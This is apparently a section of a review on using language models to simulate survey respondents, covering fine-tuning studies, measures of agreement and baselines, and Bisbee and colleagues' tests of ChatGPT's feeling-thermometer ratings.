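In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 74 respondents to a South Korean survey about COVID-19 misinformation and predicted the answers of the other 1,392. They scored each person by how much higher that person rated the accuracy of true claims than of false ones. The predicted and real scores correlated at 0.37 when a small added classifier chose among the fixed answers, but at only 0.17 when the model wrote its answer as text. An untrained model that answered one question at a time reached 0.31.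 Training on the 74 respondents therefore brought a modest gain at best, and only with the classifier. The study drew only one such training sample, so another 74 people might have given a different result.

### New questions

Accuracy fell most clearly on new questions. When Kim and Lee removed a tenth of the questions from the training data entirely, the AUC dropped to 0.701. The predicted share of positive answers was within five points of the real one in only 17.5% of cases, compared with 91.9% when only some people's answers were missing. The removed questions came from the same survey as the rest, and Kim and Lee warn that their result may not extend to topics the survey has not covered.

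They also gave GPT-4o, without further training, a respondent's answers to the ten questions most closely correlated with the target question. It predicted 70.3% of answers to new questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the trained model. This comparison favors GPT-4o, because researchers can identify those ten questions only after people have answered the target question.

Suh and colleagues tested their models on about 500 OpinionQA questions and on 133 questions from the 2022 General Social Survey. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance for the largest model, Llama-3-70B.

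| Source of the prediction | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for every option | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt without training | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| After training on SubPOP | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Training closed 41% of the gap between the best prompt and the resampled humans on OpinionQA, and 50% on the General Social Survey. This is good evidence that the gains carry over to another survey, but the trained model's error was still about three times the sampling error of the human data. The gains also varied by topic. For the smaller Llama-2-7B, the distance fell from 0.159 to 0.053 on a wave about trust in science, but only from 0.191 to 0.145 on a wave about guns, which no training wave focused on.

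Cao and colleagues report that new questions were harder than new countries for all their models. Their results support this for the four Llama and Vicuna models, but the three Qwen models did about as well on new questions as on familiar questions in the new countries.

### New groups and countries

SubPOP's training data includes no age groups. Training Llama-2-7B on this data still closed about 45% of the gap between the model and resampled humans for age groups, compared with 47% for the groups in the data. The gains were smaller for people whose race was recorded as "other" (28%) and for Orthodox Christians (30%).

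Such gains could come from better predictions for Americans in general rather than for specific groups. To check this, Suh and colleagues named one group in the prompt and compared the predictions with another group's answers. With the trained model, the mismatch was larger when the two groups differed more in education, as it is between real groups. The untrained model did not show this pattern, so training did make the predictions depend more on which group the prompt named.

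Cao and colleagues ran a similar check, with less encouraging results, by replacing the country in the prompt with another chosen at random. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, measured as one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Test | Untrained, right country | Trained, wrong country | Trained, right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| New African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
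| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| New African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |

The trained model kept 76% to 89% of its gain when the prompt named the wrong country, so most of the improvement came from better predictions of how people anywhere answer such questions. The predictions also varied less between countries than the real answers did. Cao and colleagues advise against using language models to simulate survey distributions for now, even models trained for the task.

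### Later years

None of the three studies tested a model on a year later than all of its training data. SubPOP's training questions come from Pew waves 61 to 132, while 12 of the 14 OpinionQA waves used for testing are numbered 26 to 54 and so predate them. Cao and colleagues trained and tested mainly on one round of the World Values Survey, conducted from 2017 to 2022.

Kim and Lee came closest, by hiding all answers to a question in a given year. Their average error in the share of positive answers was 3.4 points when the hidden year fell between years with data, 4.6 when it came before them all, and 4.9 when it came after them all. They call the last case forecasting, but the training data still included the same respondents' answers to other questions from that year, which a pollster predicting next year's opinions would not have.

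The design does suit years in which a survey took place but left out a question. For 624 such cases, Kim and Lee found polls by other organizations that had asked a matching question. The model's predictions differed from these polls by 12.0 points on average. Where the General Social Survey had asked the question itself, its results differed from the other polls by 11.2 points. The model therefore did almost as well as the survey, but this is a loose standard because two real surveys typically differed by 11 points.

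### The gap-filling objection

A model trained on surveys could be seen as just an elaborate way of filling gaps in them. Taday Morocho and colleagues describe Kim and Lee's work in similar terms, as filling in missing parts of time series. If that is what these models do, they should outperform simpler ways of filling gaps, not just a language model that hasn't been trained on surveys.

Kim and Lee's language model predicted individual missing answers only slightly better than matrix factorization, a standard method that finds patterns in the answers without using the question text (AUC of 0.868 versus 0.856). For trends, a simple curve fitted to each question's results in other years was more accurate than the language model, with an average error of 3.0 points versus 3.8. But a curve needs at least two years of data, and 60% of the questions appear only once. With a single year of training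 data, the language model's error was 5.1 points and matrix factorization's was 21.5, so the question text helps most when a question has little history.

Huang, Li and Shao tested the objection directly in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025). They trained models on a small sample of answers to a question, predicted the distribution of answers in the full survey, and used the distribution in the sample as a baseline. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance over five surveys for Qwen3-4B. These distances are on a different scale from the SubPOP results.

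| Source of the prediction | Distance from the full survey |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.808 |
| The training sample itself | 0.135 |
| Model trained on the sample's shares | 0.121 |
| Model trained with Huang and colleagues' method | 0.106 |

After ordinary training, the model's error is 85% lower than before but only 10% lower than the sample's. With Llama-3-8B, it was slightly higher than the sample's. Huang and colleagues add a second training stage, which estimates how answers shift when one trait changes, for example from rural to urban. It pools these shifts over many pairs of groups and uses them to adjust the predictions for small groups. They calculate that this reduces the human data needed for a given accuracy by 53% to 69%. They did not compare their method with MRP, which also pools information across groups, so the same reduction may be possible without a language model.

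Kim and Lee reply that filling gaps is useful in itself. A survey with room for ten questions per person could cover twenty if each respondent answered half and the model supplied the rest. For questions nobody has asked, they would use predictions to help choose survey questions and hypotheses, but they advise against basing high-stakes decisions on them. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) takes a similar position because AI-generated answers can contain biases that are hard to audit. *Aplaud* (2026) applies the idea to individuals, using past participants' answers to predict how they would respond to a follow-up question.

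The SubPOP results answer the objection better, because the model had no human answers to the new questions to work from. But they lack a simple baseline, such as copying the answers to the most similar training question. Cao and colleagues' simple baselines all scored far below their trained models. For example, averaging the training countries' answers to the same question scored only 0.509 for the African countries. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.826 that their trained model reached with the wrong country in the prompt, because that score suggests that answers from elsewhere are a fairly good guide.

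### The cost in human data

Training requires human answers from the same field, and more data brings diminishing returns. Training on a quarter of SubPOP produced 72% to 78% of the improvement from the full dataset. Suh and colleagues estimate that lowering Mistral-7B's distance from 0.096 to 0.07 would take 25 times as much data. SubPOP already uses 53 Pew waves, and Pew runs about 20 a year, so collecting that much data from Pew's panel alone would take more than 60 years.

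The data also need careful preparation. Suh and colleagues dropped questions that depended on earlier ones and had GPT-4o reword others that made no sense on their own. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) says that the amount of human data needed is unpredictable, which makes projects hard to budget for.

These studies don't show that a trained model can follow changes in opinion by itself, so a researcher also needs recent human answers on the same subject, at least to check the predictions. The researcher can also use those answers to retrain the model or correct its estimates.

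## Measuring agreement and choosing a baseline

A silicon sample can match human answers well on one measure and badly on another. Researchers can score how closely it reproduces individual people's answers, the share of a group giving each answer, or the relationships between answers to different questions. Any score means little unless the reader knows how well a trivial guess would do on the same questions.

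### Individual answers

Proportion agreement is the share of respondents whose simulated answer matches their real one. Cohen's kappa adjusts it for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement we would expect by chance if the overall shares stayed the same but the simulated answers were unrelated to the individual respondents. p_e is the sum, over all possible answers, of the human share multiplied by the simulated share.

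The tetrachoric correlation treats each yes-or-no vote as a continuous leaning that crosses a threshold. Software sets the thresholds a and b to match the overall human and simulated shares. It then finds the correlation ρ between the two leanings, X and Y, that satisfies

P(X > a and Y > b; ρ) = share of respondents who are Republican voters in both sources

Because the thresholds absorb any difference in the overall shares, this correlation can be high even when the predicted total is wrong.

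For Black respondents in 2012, Argyle and colleagues report an agreement of 0.97, a kappa of 0.31 and a tetrachoric correlation of 0.71. A hypothetical group of 1,000 voters comes very close to all three figures:

| | GPT-3 predicts Romney | GPT-3 predicts Obama |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for Romney | 7 | 15 |
| Voted for Obama | 15 | 963 |

GPT-3 correctly predicts the votes of 970 of the 1,000 people, but always answering "Obama" would be correct for 978. Kappa is low because chance agreement is already 95.7%, and GPT-3 exceeds it by only 1.3 of the possible 4.3 percentage points. The correlation is high because GPT-3 identifies 7 of the 22 Romney voters, while random assignment would identify about 0.5 on average.

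Kappa and the correlation therefore depend on a few people. If GPT-3 had correctly identified four Romney voters instead of seven, with the same totals, agreement would fall only to 96.4%, but kappa would fall to 0.16 and the correlation to about 0.5. Argyle and colleagues warn that both measures perform badly when more than 95% of people fall in one cell of the table. For such a group, the data show that GPT-3 got the total about right, but provide little evidence about whether it can identify the few people who vote differently from the rest.

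For answers on a numerical scale, the mean absolute error gives credit for near misses:

MAE = (1/n) · Σ_i |x_i − y_i|

Here x_i is a person's answer and y_i is the simulated answer. Peng and colleagues report a distance-based accuracy for digital twins, which is this error rescaled, so it can also look good when every twin gives the same answer.

### Shares, spread and relationships

Two measures compare whole distributions of answers. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the human shares p and the simulated shares q with their average m:

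JS = ½ Σ_k p_k · log₂(p_k / m_k) + ½ Σ_k q_k · log₂(q_k / m_k)

Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 to 1, but its values are hard to interpret. If 30% of a group supports a policy and the model's estimate is 10%, the divergence is only 0.05. Some papers report its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.22 for the same error. Both measures ignore the order of the answer options.

The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, takes the order into account. For N ordered options,

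W = Σ_k |P_k − Q_k|, for k = 1 to N − 1

where P_k and Q_k are the human and simulated shares choosing option k or lower. Suppose half of a group chooses 1 on a five-point scale and half chooses 5, while every simulated respondent chooses 3. The averages are identical, but W is 2, because each answer must move two steps. The measure assumes that all steps are equally large. Some researchers also divide it by the length of the scale, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

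Neither measure reveals errors that cancel between groups unless the researcher calculates it within each group. For example, if support for a policy is 30% in one group and 70% in another of equal size, a model that estimates 10% and 90% gets the overall figure of 50% right but is off by 20 percentage points in each group.

| | Real answers | Simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Topline | 50% | 50% |
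| Gap between the groups | 40 points | 80 points |
| Variance across the whole sample | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variance within each group | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Cramér's V between group and answer | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The topline matches exactly and both distances are zero for the whole sample, but each group is off by 20 points. The ratio of simulated to human variance is also a perfect 1 for the whole sample. Within the groups it is 0.43, so the simulated members of each group agree with each other far too much. Many papers instead report the ratio of standard deviations, which is the square root of the variance ratio. Here it is 0.65, which makes the same loss of variety look smaller.

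Cramér's V does detect the exaggerated difference between the groups:

V = √( χ² / (n · (min(r, c) − 1)) )

Here χ² measures how far the counts in a table with r rows and c columns depart from those expected if group and answer were unrelated. However, V does not indicate which group favors which answer, so if the model had swapped the two groups' answers, V would still be 0.4 and the topline would still be 50%.

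The choice of denominator can change which model looks worse. Suchecki and Florès found that profiles determined Gemini's answers more strongly than GPT-5-mini's when they divided by the variance of the human answers. Dividing by the variance of each model's own answers instead gives a higher figure for GPT-5-mini (0.73) than for Gemini (0.70), because GPT-5-mini's answers varied less overall.

Agreement can also reward exaggeration. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) measures accuracy by the expected match rate, the sum of the products of the real and predicted shares. As *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) points out, spreading a prediction over less common answers lowers this rate. The Brier score avoids the problem. It adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the actual answer, which counts as 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. For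 the group with 30% support, the two measures rank the same three predictions in opposite orders:

| Predicted support | Expected matches | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (correct) | 58% | 0.42 |
| 10% | 66% | 0.50 |
| 0% | 70% | 0.60 |

### What a score has to beat

The simplest baseline uses no information about the respondent and predicts the average of other people's answers to the same question. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) compared this baseline with language-model predictions in four datasets. A perfect match scores 100, but scoring details differ between the rows.

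| Predictions | Language model | Average answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, four ANES attitude questions | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| Digital twins, held-back questions | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| Digital twins, new studies | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Fine-tuned model, 40 new social science studies | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The models' predictions contain some information about individuals. Ahn and colleagues subtracted each question's average human answer from both the real and the simulated answers, then squared the correlation between what remained. The result was 10.8% for GPT-3 and between 1.8% and 5.3% in the other datasets. GPT-3's answers varied almost exactly as much as people's, so a realistic spread is weak evidence that a model can predict who holds which view.

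Predicting the average answer for everyone shows what score is possible without telling people apart. It can't replace a simulation, because a researcher can calculate the average only after people have answered the question. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that used simulated answers. Six compared predictions with individual people's answers to several questions, and none of those six reported this baseline. The baseline matters for choices as well as opinions. In the economic games run by Park and colleagues, predicting the average choice for everyone produced an error of 0.28, about the same as the simulations.

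A stricter baseline uses the traits in the backstory, for example by predicting the most common answer among people with the same demographics. If the prompt states the respondent's party, the baseline should include it. In *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025), shuffling party identification among respondents lowered a regression's accuracy in predicting votes by about 31 points, roughly four times as much as shuffling age. Most respondents voted for the party they identified with. Party was also the best single predictor in GPT-3's backstories, so a vote simulation should at least be more accurate than predicting that everyone votes for their own party.

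*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested how well language models predicted which policy proposals Brazilians preferred, using proposals by the presidential candidates Lula and Bolsonaro. The models were more accurate than a rule based only on people's political side in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals by the same candidate, where the rule can't be applied and guessing would be right half the time.

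A statistical model fitted to human answers shows how much information the backstories contain. Ahn and colleagues fitted a regression to the same records that describe the digital twins. It explained 15.4% of the differences between people on the held-back questions, while the twins explained 5.3%. This is not a fair comparison for a question nobody has answered, because the regression learned from other participants' answers to the held-back questions. But the records clearly contained information that the language model did not use.

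*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a more favorable comparison for group results. On held-out questions from familiar surveys, its system misplaced 4.5% of answers on average, compared with 5.1% for a demographic statistical model and 5.6% for using the national result. The gain over the national result is about one answer in a hundred.

### Human ceilings

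Sampling error in the human survey also limits how closely a simulation can be expected to match it. Two random samples of 500 people often differ by two or three percentage points on an evenly divided question, so a simulation that comes within three points of one such survey may be as accurate as a second survey. Researchers can estimate this limit for any measure of agreement by splitting the human respondents in half and comparing the halves. The expected agreement is lower for small groups because their human results are less certain.

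For individual predictions, the usual ceiling is how consistently people repeat their own answers. In Toubia's digital-twin dataset, this consistency was 81.7% on the distance-based accuracy measure. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the test, the twins reached 89.0% of human consistency, while predicting the average answer for everyone reached 92.6%.

But the twins score poorly when the measure removes the question averages. People's deviations from the average answer correlated at 0.61 between the two rounds, so about 61% of the variation was stable enough to predict. The twins explained 5.3% of the variation, about 9% of what a perfect predictor could achieve. Toubia and Peng and colleagues reached opposite verdicts on the same twins because Toubia used distance-based accuracy and Peng and colleagues used the correlation across people.

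### A benchmark against a naive predictor

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models on ten General Social Survey questions about topics such as happiness, abortion and confidence in banks. The prompts stated age, sex, race, education, region, political views and party. The naive predictor used a separate half of the respondents and chose the most common answer among those with the same education, race, sex and political views. If fewer than 20 people matched, it fell back on education and race alone, and then on the whole sample.

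| Predictor | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the prompt's traits | 62.2% |
| Naive demographic lookup | 58.9% |
| Random forest | 58.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6% |

Asking the models for probabilities instead of single answers raised Sonnet's score to 58.9%, which tied the lookup, and no model beat the lookup. The models also assigned less probability to the true answers than the lookup did, so the result doesn't depend on counting only exact matches.

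The lookup drew on thousands of real answers to the same questions, so a tie means that Sonnet predicted answers about as well as a large survey table. A model that does this could be useful where no such table exists. On 16 World Values Survey questions in 63 countries, however, the lookup was right 38.8% of the time and no model exceeded 28%.

The same models did well on toplines. When they stated probabilities, their Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human shares on the General Social Survey was 0.01 to 0.02. Leaving out missing answers could also inflate a model's accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B gave unusable probabilities in 57% of cases, and counting these as wrong lowers its accuracy from 51% to 22%.

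### Whole answer profiles

Matching a group's shares on every question does not guarantee realistic respondents. Suppose half of a group supports both gun control and abortion rights, and half opposes both. A silicon sample in which half the respondents support only gun control and half support only abortion rights would match both shares, even though nobody in the group holds either combination of views.

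Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, developed a measure that detects this. They represented each person by their answers to 100 questions and found the most similar simulated respondent. Their respondent coverage gap is

RCG = D(human to nearest simulated) / D(human to nearest other human)

where D is the 95th percentile of the distances. A separate human sample scores about 1, and higher values mean that the simulation leaves some kinds of people out. The table covers Americans in the World Values Survey and the 2024 ANES.

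| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model of shares and pairwise links | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn independently | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models, shares corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Six language models, uncorrected | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

Correcting the models' shares on every question helped, but the models still fell well short of a human sample. Kumagae and Kaneko fitted the statistical generators to the same people they used for testing, which gave the generators an advantage. Even so, the uncorrected models did worse than drawing each answer independently, a method that preserves no links between a person's answers within a group.

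An existing correlation score did not detect the problem. On the World Values Survey, the independent draws scored 0.994, compared with 0.995 for two halves of the human sample. The score depends only on how answer shares vary between groups, so shuffling each question's answers among a group's members leaves it unchanged, even though the shuffling destroys every individual profile.

The distance in the other direction, from each simulated respondent to the nearest human, shows how a model fails. Some models produced mostly typical respondents and left out unusual ones. On the ANES, others produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent. Larger simulated samples narrowed the coverage gap, but Kumagae and Kaneko found that three models still scored 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey with 10,000 simulated respondents per group.

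### How the analyst's choices change the result

In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) simulated 85 people's answers to two psychological scales, one on belief in a just world and one on feelings toward Black and white Americans. He tested 252 set-ups, varying the model, the temperature or reasoning effort, the demographic detail, and whether the model answered questions together or separately.

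The two scales correlated at 0.26 among the real participants. Across the set-ups, the simulated correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. GPT-3.5 came close with 0.24 at a temperature of 1, but the same set-up gave 0.00 at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. Set-ups that ranked people better on the just-world scale tended to reproduce the correlation between the scales less well. Matching the distribution on one scale did not predict matching it on the other.

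With only 85 people, the human correlation is uncertain, so the study's results don't show which set-up is best. In a larger test, Cummins reran the third GPT-3 study by Argyle and colleagues with 500 ANES respondents and 66 set-ups, of which 53 produced usable results. The correlation between the human and simulated values of Cramér's V ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the original GPT-3 answers. The set-up with the highest correlation had a larger average error in V than the original (0.09 against 0.05), so which one was better depends on the measure.

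Cummins recommends choosing the measure in advance and selecting a set-up on one part of the human data before testing it on another. The set-up chosen for the ANES data held up fairly well, with its correlation falling only from 0.88 to 0.80 in the second half. But the error of the one chosen for the two scales grew from 0.003 to 0.381 when tested, which shows how easily a small sample can make a poor set-up look excellent.

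### A checklist for fidelity claims

1. Identify whether the score concerns individuals, toplines, groups or relationships, and do not extend it to the others.
2. Look for the score of a constant guess on the same questions and people.
3. Check for a regression on the traits in the prompt, including party if the prompt states it.
4. Compare the score with a human ceiling. If the researchers divided by that ceiling, divide the baseline by it too.
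5. Read the errors and variances within groups, along with the number of people in each.
6. Count refusals and unusable answers.
7. Find out how many set-ups the researchers tried, and whether they tested the chosen one on human answers they had not used to choose it.

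## Why correct averages can hide wrong variation and relationships

A silicon sample can match the human average on every question even when its simulated respondents agree with each other too much or their attitudes depend on the wrong traits. *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo for both problems. The team chose it because it was the most popular model open to researchers when they began in 2023. The model is now outdated, but later studies have found several of the same errors in much newer models.

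### The feeling thermometer test

A feeling thermometer asks people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as neutral. Bisbee and colleagues simulated 7,530 respondents from the 2016 and 2020 ANES. Each prompt gave the year, then described the respondent, starting with "You are a" and listing age, marital status, race, gender, education, income, ideology, voter registration, party and interest in politics. The instructions were to answer from this person's perspective and "use only knowledge about politics that they would have".

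ChatGPT rated 16 groups, including the two parties, liberals, Muslims and Christians, in a single table with a short explanation for each score. The researchers requested 30 such tables per respondent at a temperature of 1, which produced about 3.6 million ratings. The ANES had asked about 11 of the 16 groups.

All 11 simulated averages fell within one standard deviation of the corresponding human averages, and the order of the groups from coldest to warmest was largely the same. But this is a loose test. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a simulated average that is 20 points off would pass.

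The match was worse when the researchers divided respondents by party and race, with many averages off by 10 to 20 points. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and simulated Republicans were also too extreme. These errors largely offset each other in the overall averages.

The simulated ratings also varied too little. On average, they were 40% as variable as the human ratings, according to the paper's supplement, *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024). This comparison uses one simulated answer per person, because averaging 30 answers would itself have reduced the variation. Lower temperatures reduced the variation further, and temperatures above 1 produced gibberish or unusable tables.

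If a model gives everyone the typical answer for their profile, as Suchecki and Florès found in Europe, it can get the mean roughly right but lose the spread. For each respondent, they estimated the average answer of people with the same profile. This average correlated at 0.44 with real people's answers, but at 0.59 with the answers simulated by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.55 with those simulated by GPT-5-mini.

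### False precision

Suppose that people rate a group at 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 25. A model's ratings average 65, with a standard deviation of 10. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, the mean ± 1.96 × (standard deviation / √n), gives these results:

| Sample | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 1,000 people | 58.5 to 61.5 |
| 1,000 simulated respondents | 64.4 to 65.6 |
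| 100,000 simulated respondents | 64.9 to 65.1 |

The simulated intervals are narrow, but neither contains the true average of 60. The expected squared error of a simulated average is

bias² + σ² / n

where the bias is the model's systematic error (5 points here), σ is the standard deviation of the simulated answers and n is their number. More simulated respondents reduce only the second term. With 1,000 of them, that term is already 0.1, compared with 25 for the squared bias, so further answers make the estimate look more certain without making it noticeably more accurate. Correcting the spread alone would not solve the problem either. With a standard deviation of 25, the interval for 1,000 simulated respondents would run from 63.5 to 66.5.

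Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, measured how often such intervals fail, using the simulated ratings that Bisbee and colleagues had published. They calculated the average rating of each of the 11 groups among Democrats, Republicans and independents in 2020, which made 33 averages. Intervals meant to contain the true value 85% of the time contained it for only one of the 33 averages (3%). When Tan and Zrnic widened the intervals to allow for the model's errors on the 2016 survey, they contained the true value for 97% of the averages, but they were typically 29.8 points wide. An ordinary 85% interval from 1,600 ratings with a standard deviation of 10 would be less than one point wide.

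The newer GPT-4o did no better in a second test, on approval of the American president. Tan and Zrnic simulated respondents from 12 waves of Pew's panel between 2017 and 2024 and divided them into four regions, which made 48 cases. In each case, they estimated approval among the president's party and among the opposing party. The intervals based only on simulated answers never contained both true values. In the two most recent waves, GPT-4o put approval at around 95% in the president's party and near zero in the other. Across all the waves, real approval was roughly 60% to 85% in the president's party and roughly 3% to 17% in the other.

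#### Planning a survey with simulated answers

Argyle and colleagues had proposed using silicon samples to prepare human surveys, which often involves working out how many people to interview. Bisbee and colleagues tested this use with a question about partisan hostility. In 2012, American partisans rated their own party 47.4 points above the other on average. The researchers calculated how many respondents a new survey would need to detect the change since then. They used the change and spread in the human data, in ChatGPT's answers, and in answers from Falcon-40B-Instruct, one of the best open-weight models of mid-2023.

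| | ANES respondents | ChatGPT 3.5 | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the gap since 2012 | +7.8 | +12.5 | −17.5 |
| Standard deviation | 31.4 | 16.1 | 19.9 |
| People needed for an 80% chance of detection | 129 | 16 | 13 |
| People needed for a 99% chance | 299 | 35 | 26 |

The number of respondents needed is roughly proportional to (standard deviation / change)². ChatGPT's narrow spread alone reduces this number by a factor of 3.8, and its exaggerated change reduces it by a further factor of 2.6. A researcher who relied on ChatGPT's figures and interviewed 16 people would have about a 15% chance of detecting the real change, rather than 80%. A researcher who relied on Falcon's figures would also expect hostility to have fallen when it had risen.

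### The regression test

Political scientists often want to know how an attitude varies with one trait when other traits stay the same, for example whether older people feel warmer toward Democrats than younger people with the same income and ideology. A regression coefficient estimates this difference. To compare human and simulated coefficients, Bisbee and colleagues combined both sets of ratings in one equation:

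rating = α + γS + Σ_k β_k x_k + Σ_k λ_k (S · x_k) + ε

Here S is 1 for a simulated rating and 0 for a human one, and x_k is a trait from the backstory. The trait's coefficient is β_k for human ratings and β_k + λ_k for simulated ones. For example, if each year of age raises human ratings by 0.1 points and lowers simulated ones by 0.1, then β is 0.1 and λ is −0.2. α is the average rating when all the traits are zero, γ is a general difference between the two sources, and ε is unexplained variation.

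The researchers fitted this equation 22 times, once for each of the 11 groups in each year. The human and simulated coefficients differed significantly in 48% of comparisons. If the true coefficients had been identical, about 5% would have differed significantly by chance. Of the pairs that differed significantly, 32% had opposite signs, which is about 15% of all pairs. In those cases, a researcher using the simulated data would have concluded that a trait made people warmer toward a group when the human data suggested it made them colder, or the reverse.

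These percentages don't measure how large the errors were. In a survey of thousands of people, a small difference can be statistically significant, and a small error can flip the sign of a coefficient near zero. The pattern across traits is more informative. The coefficients for ideology were close to the human ones, those for party were too strong, and those for most other traits were much less accurate.

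ChatGPT reproduced the familiar association between age and feelings toward the parties, but not how much of it was due to other traits. Before any adjustment for those traits, older people in the ANES felt warmer toward the Republican Party and cooler toward the Democratic Party, and ChatGPT exaggerated this pattern. But older Americans also tend to be more conservative. After the researchers controlled for ideology and the other traits, age had no clear relationship with feelings toward the parties in 2016, and in 2020 older people were, if anything, slightly warmer toward the Democrats. In the simulated data, older people remained cooler toward the Democrats even after the same adjustment.

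The narrow spread also made too many relationships look statistically significant. In the 2020 human data, being registered to vote had a marginally significant relationship with feelings toward one of the 11 groups, while in the simulated data the relationship was significant for nine.

Accuracy was also poor on a different kind of question, whether the government should finance projects that create jobs. Bisbee and colleagues took it from a 2016 international survey and this time gave ChatGPT no political traits. The simulated respondents matched 92% of the Americans who did not oppose the idea but only 5% of those who did. The overall match still looked good because most of the Americans surveyed did not oppose it.

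### Changing the prompt

The researchers also tried a prompt with only demographic traits and another with only political ones. The political prompt was about as accurate as the full one. Without political traits, errors rose sharply in the ratings of politically charged groups, such as the parties, liberals, Muslims, and gay and lesbian people. If the simulated ratings matched the human ones perfectly, a line fitted to the two would have a slope of 1. The slope was 0.63 with the full prompt and 0.09 with demographics alone.

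A reviewer suggested that a second-person prompt ("You are") might lead the model to reproduce people's tendency to overestimate how extreme their political opponents are. Changing the prompt to first person ("I am") did reduce the exaggerated hostility between the parties, but it increased the average error in predicting individual respondents' feelings toward every group except liberals and Muslims. A researcher studying polarization might therefore prefer the first-person prompt, but the original would be better for studying feelings toward Christians.

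### The same prompt three months later

Bisbee and colleagues ran a simpler prompt in April, June and July 2023. They requested 20 sets of ratings for each of 1,440 combinations of age, race, gender, education, income and party. OpenAI updated ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo on June 25, between the second and third runs.

The June ratings differed from the April ones about as much as two random samples from the April ratings would. The July ratings had changed much more:

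July rating ≈ 19 + 0.75 × April rating

A rating of 10 in April thus corresponded to about 27 in July, and a rating of 90 to about 87, so the update mainly made the coldest ratings warmer. Among simulated respondents of the same party, the April and July ratings were almost uncorrelated, although random variation between answers may explain some of this.

The change affected the researchers' conclusions. Their main finding had been exaggerated hostility in the April data, where the gap between ratings of Democrats and Republicans was about 6.5 times as large as in the ANES. Later runs mostly still showed exaggeration, but less strongly and less consistently, so the researchers moved this result to the supplement.

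Such changes are a serious problem for anyone repeating a study that used a closed model. OpenAI offered the earlier version only until September 2023, and the paper appeared in May 2024, so readers could check the calculations on the published answers but could not generate new answers with the same model. Fixing the random seed, an option OpenAI added in November 2023, makes repeated answers more consistent but does not bring back a withdrawn version. A company that tracks opinion with simulated polls could also mistake a model update for a change in public opinion.

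Researchers can avoid this by storing a copy of an open-weight model, if they can afford to run it. Running Falcon to rate only the two parties took 59 hours of rented computing time and cost $265.50.

### GPT-4 and Falcon

Bisbee and colleagues repeated part of the test with GPT-4, asking it to rate each party, liberals and conservatives once per respondent. The slope between human and simulated ratings was 0.58, slightly worse than the 0.63 for ChatGPT 3.5. GPT-4's ratings of liberals and conservatives varied less than people's, but its ratings of the parties varied more, so newer models do not always produce too little variation. The comparison is imperfect because the GPT-4 run took place after the June update.

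Bisbee and colleagues found that Falcon's average ratings of the two parties were within 0.2 standard deviations of the human averages, a closer match than the "within one standard deviation" reported for ChatGPT. But 49% of Falcon's regression coefficients differed significantly from the human ones, and 36% of those had the opposite sign. Its ratings also varied less, with a standard deviation just under 60% of the human one. Part of this shortfall comes from the method, because Falcon often returned unusable text and the researchers averaged up to ten answers per respondent.

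Falcon made the parties look less hostile than they are, while ChatGPT made them look more hostile, so correcting for one model's errors could make another model's answers worse.

### Does this contradict the GPT-3 results?

Bisbee and colleagues' results are not a failed replication of Argyle and colleagues' study, because the procedures differed. Argyle and colleagues' vote study gave a base model first-person descriptions and read its token probabilities, whereas Bisbee and colleagues gave a chat model second-person descriptions and had it write numbers. They acknowledge that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT partly to avoid the kind of judgments about social groups that they asked it to make.

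The difference in models probably matters, because Grief-Albert and colleagues found exaggerated group differences only in the further-trained models. Reading ChatGPT's token probabilities might not have helped, though, since GPT-3.5's token probabilities did badly in the tests by Meister and colleagues.

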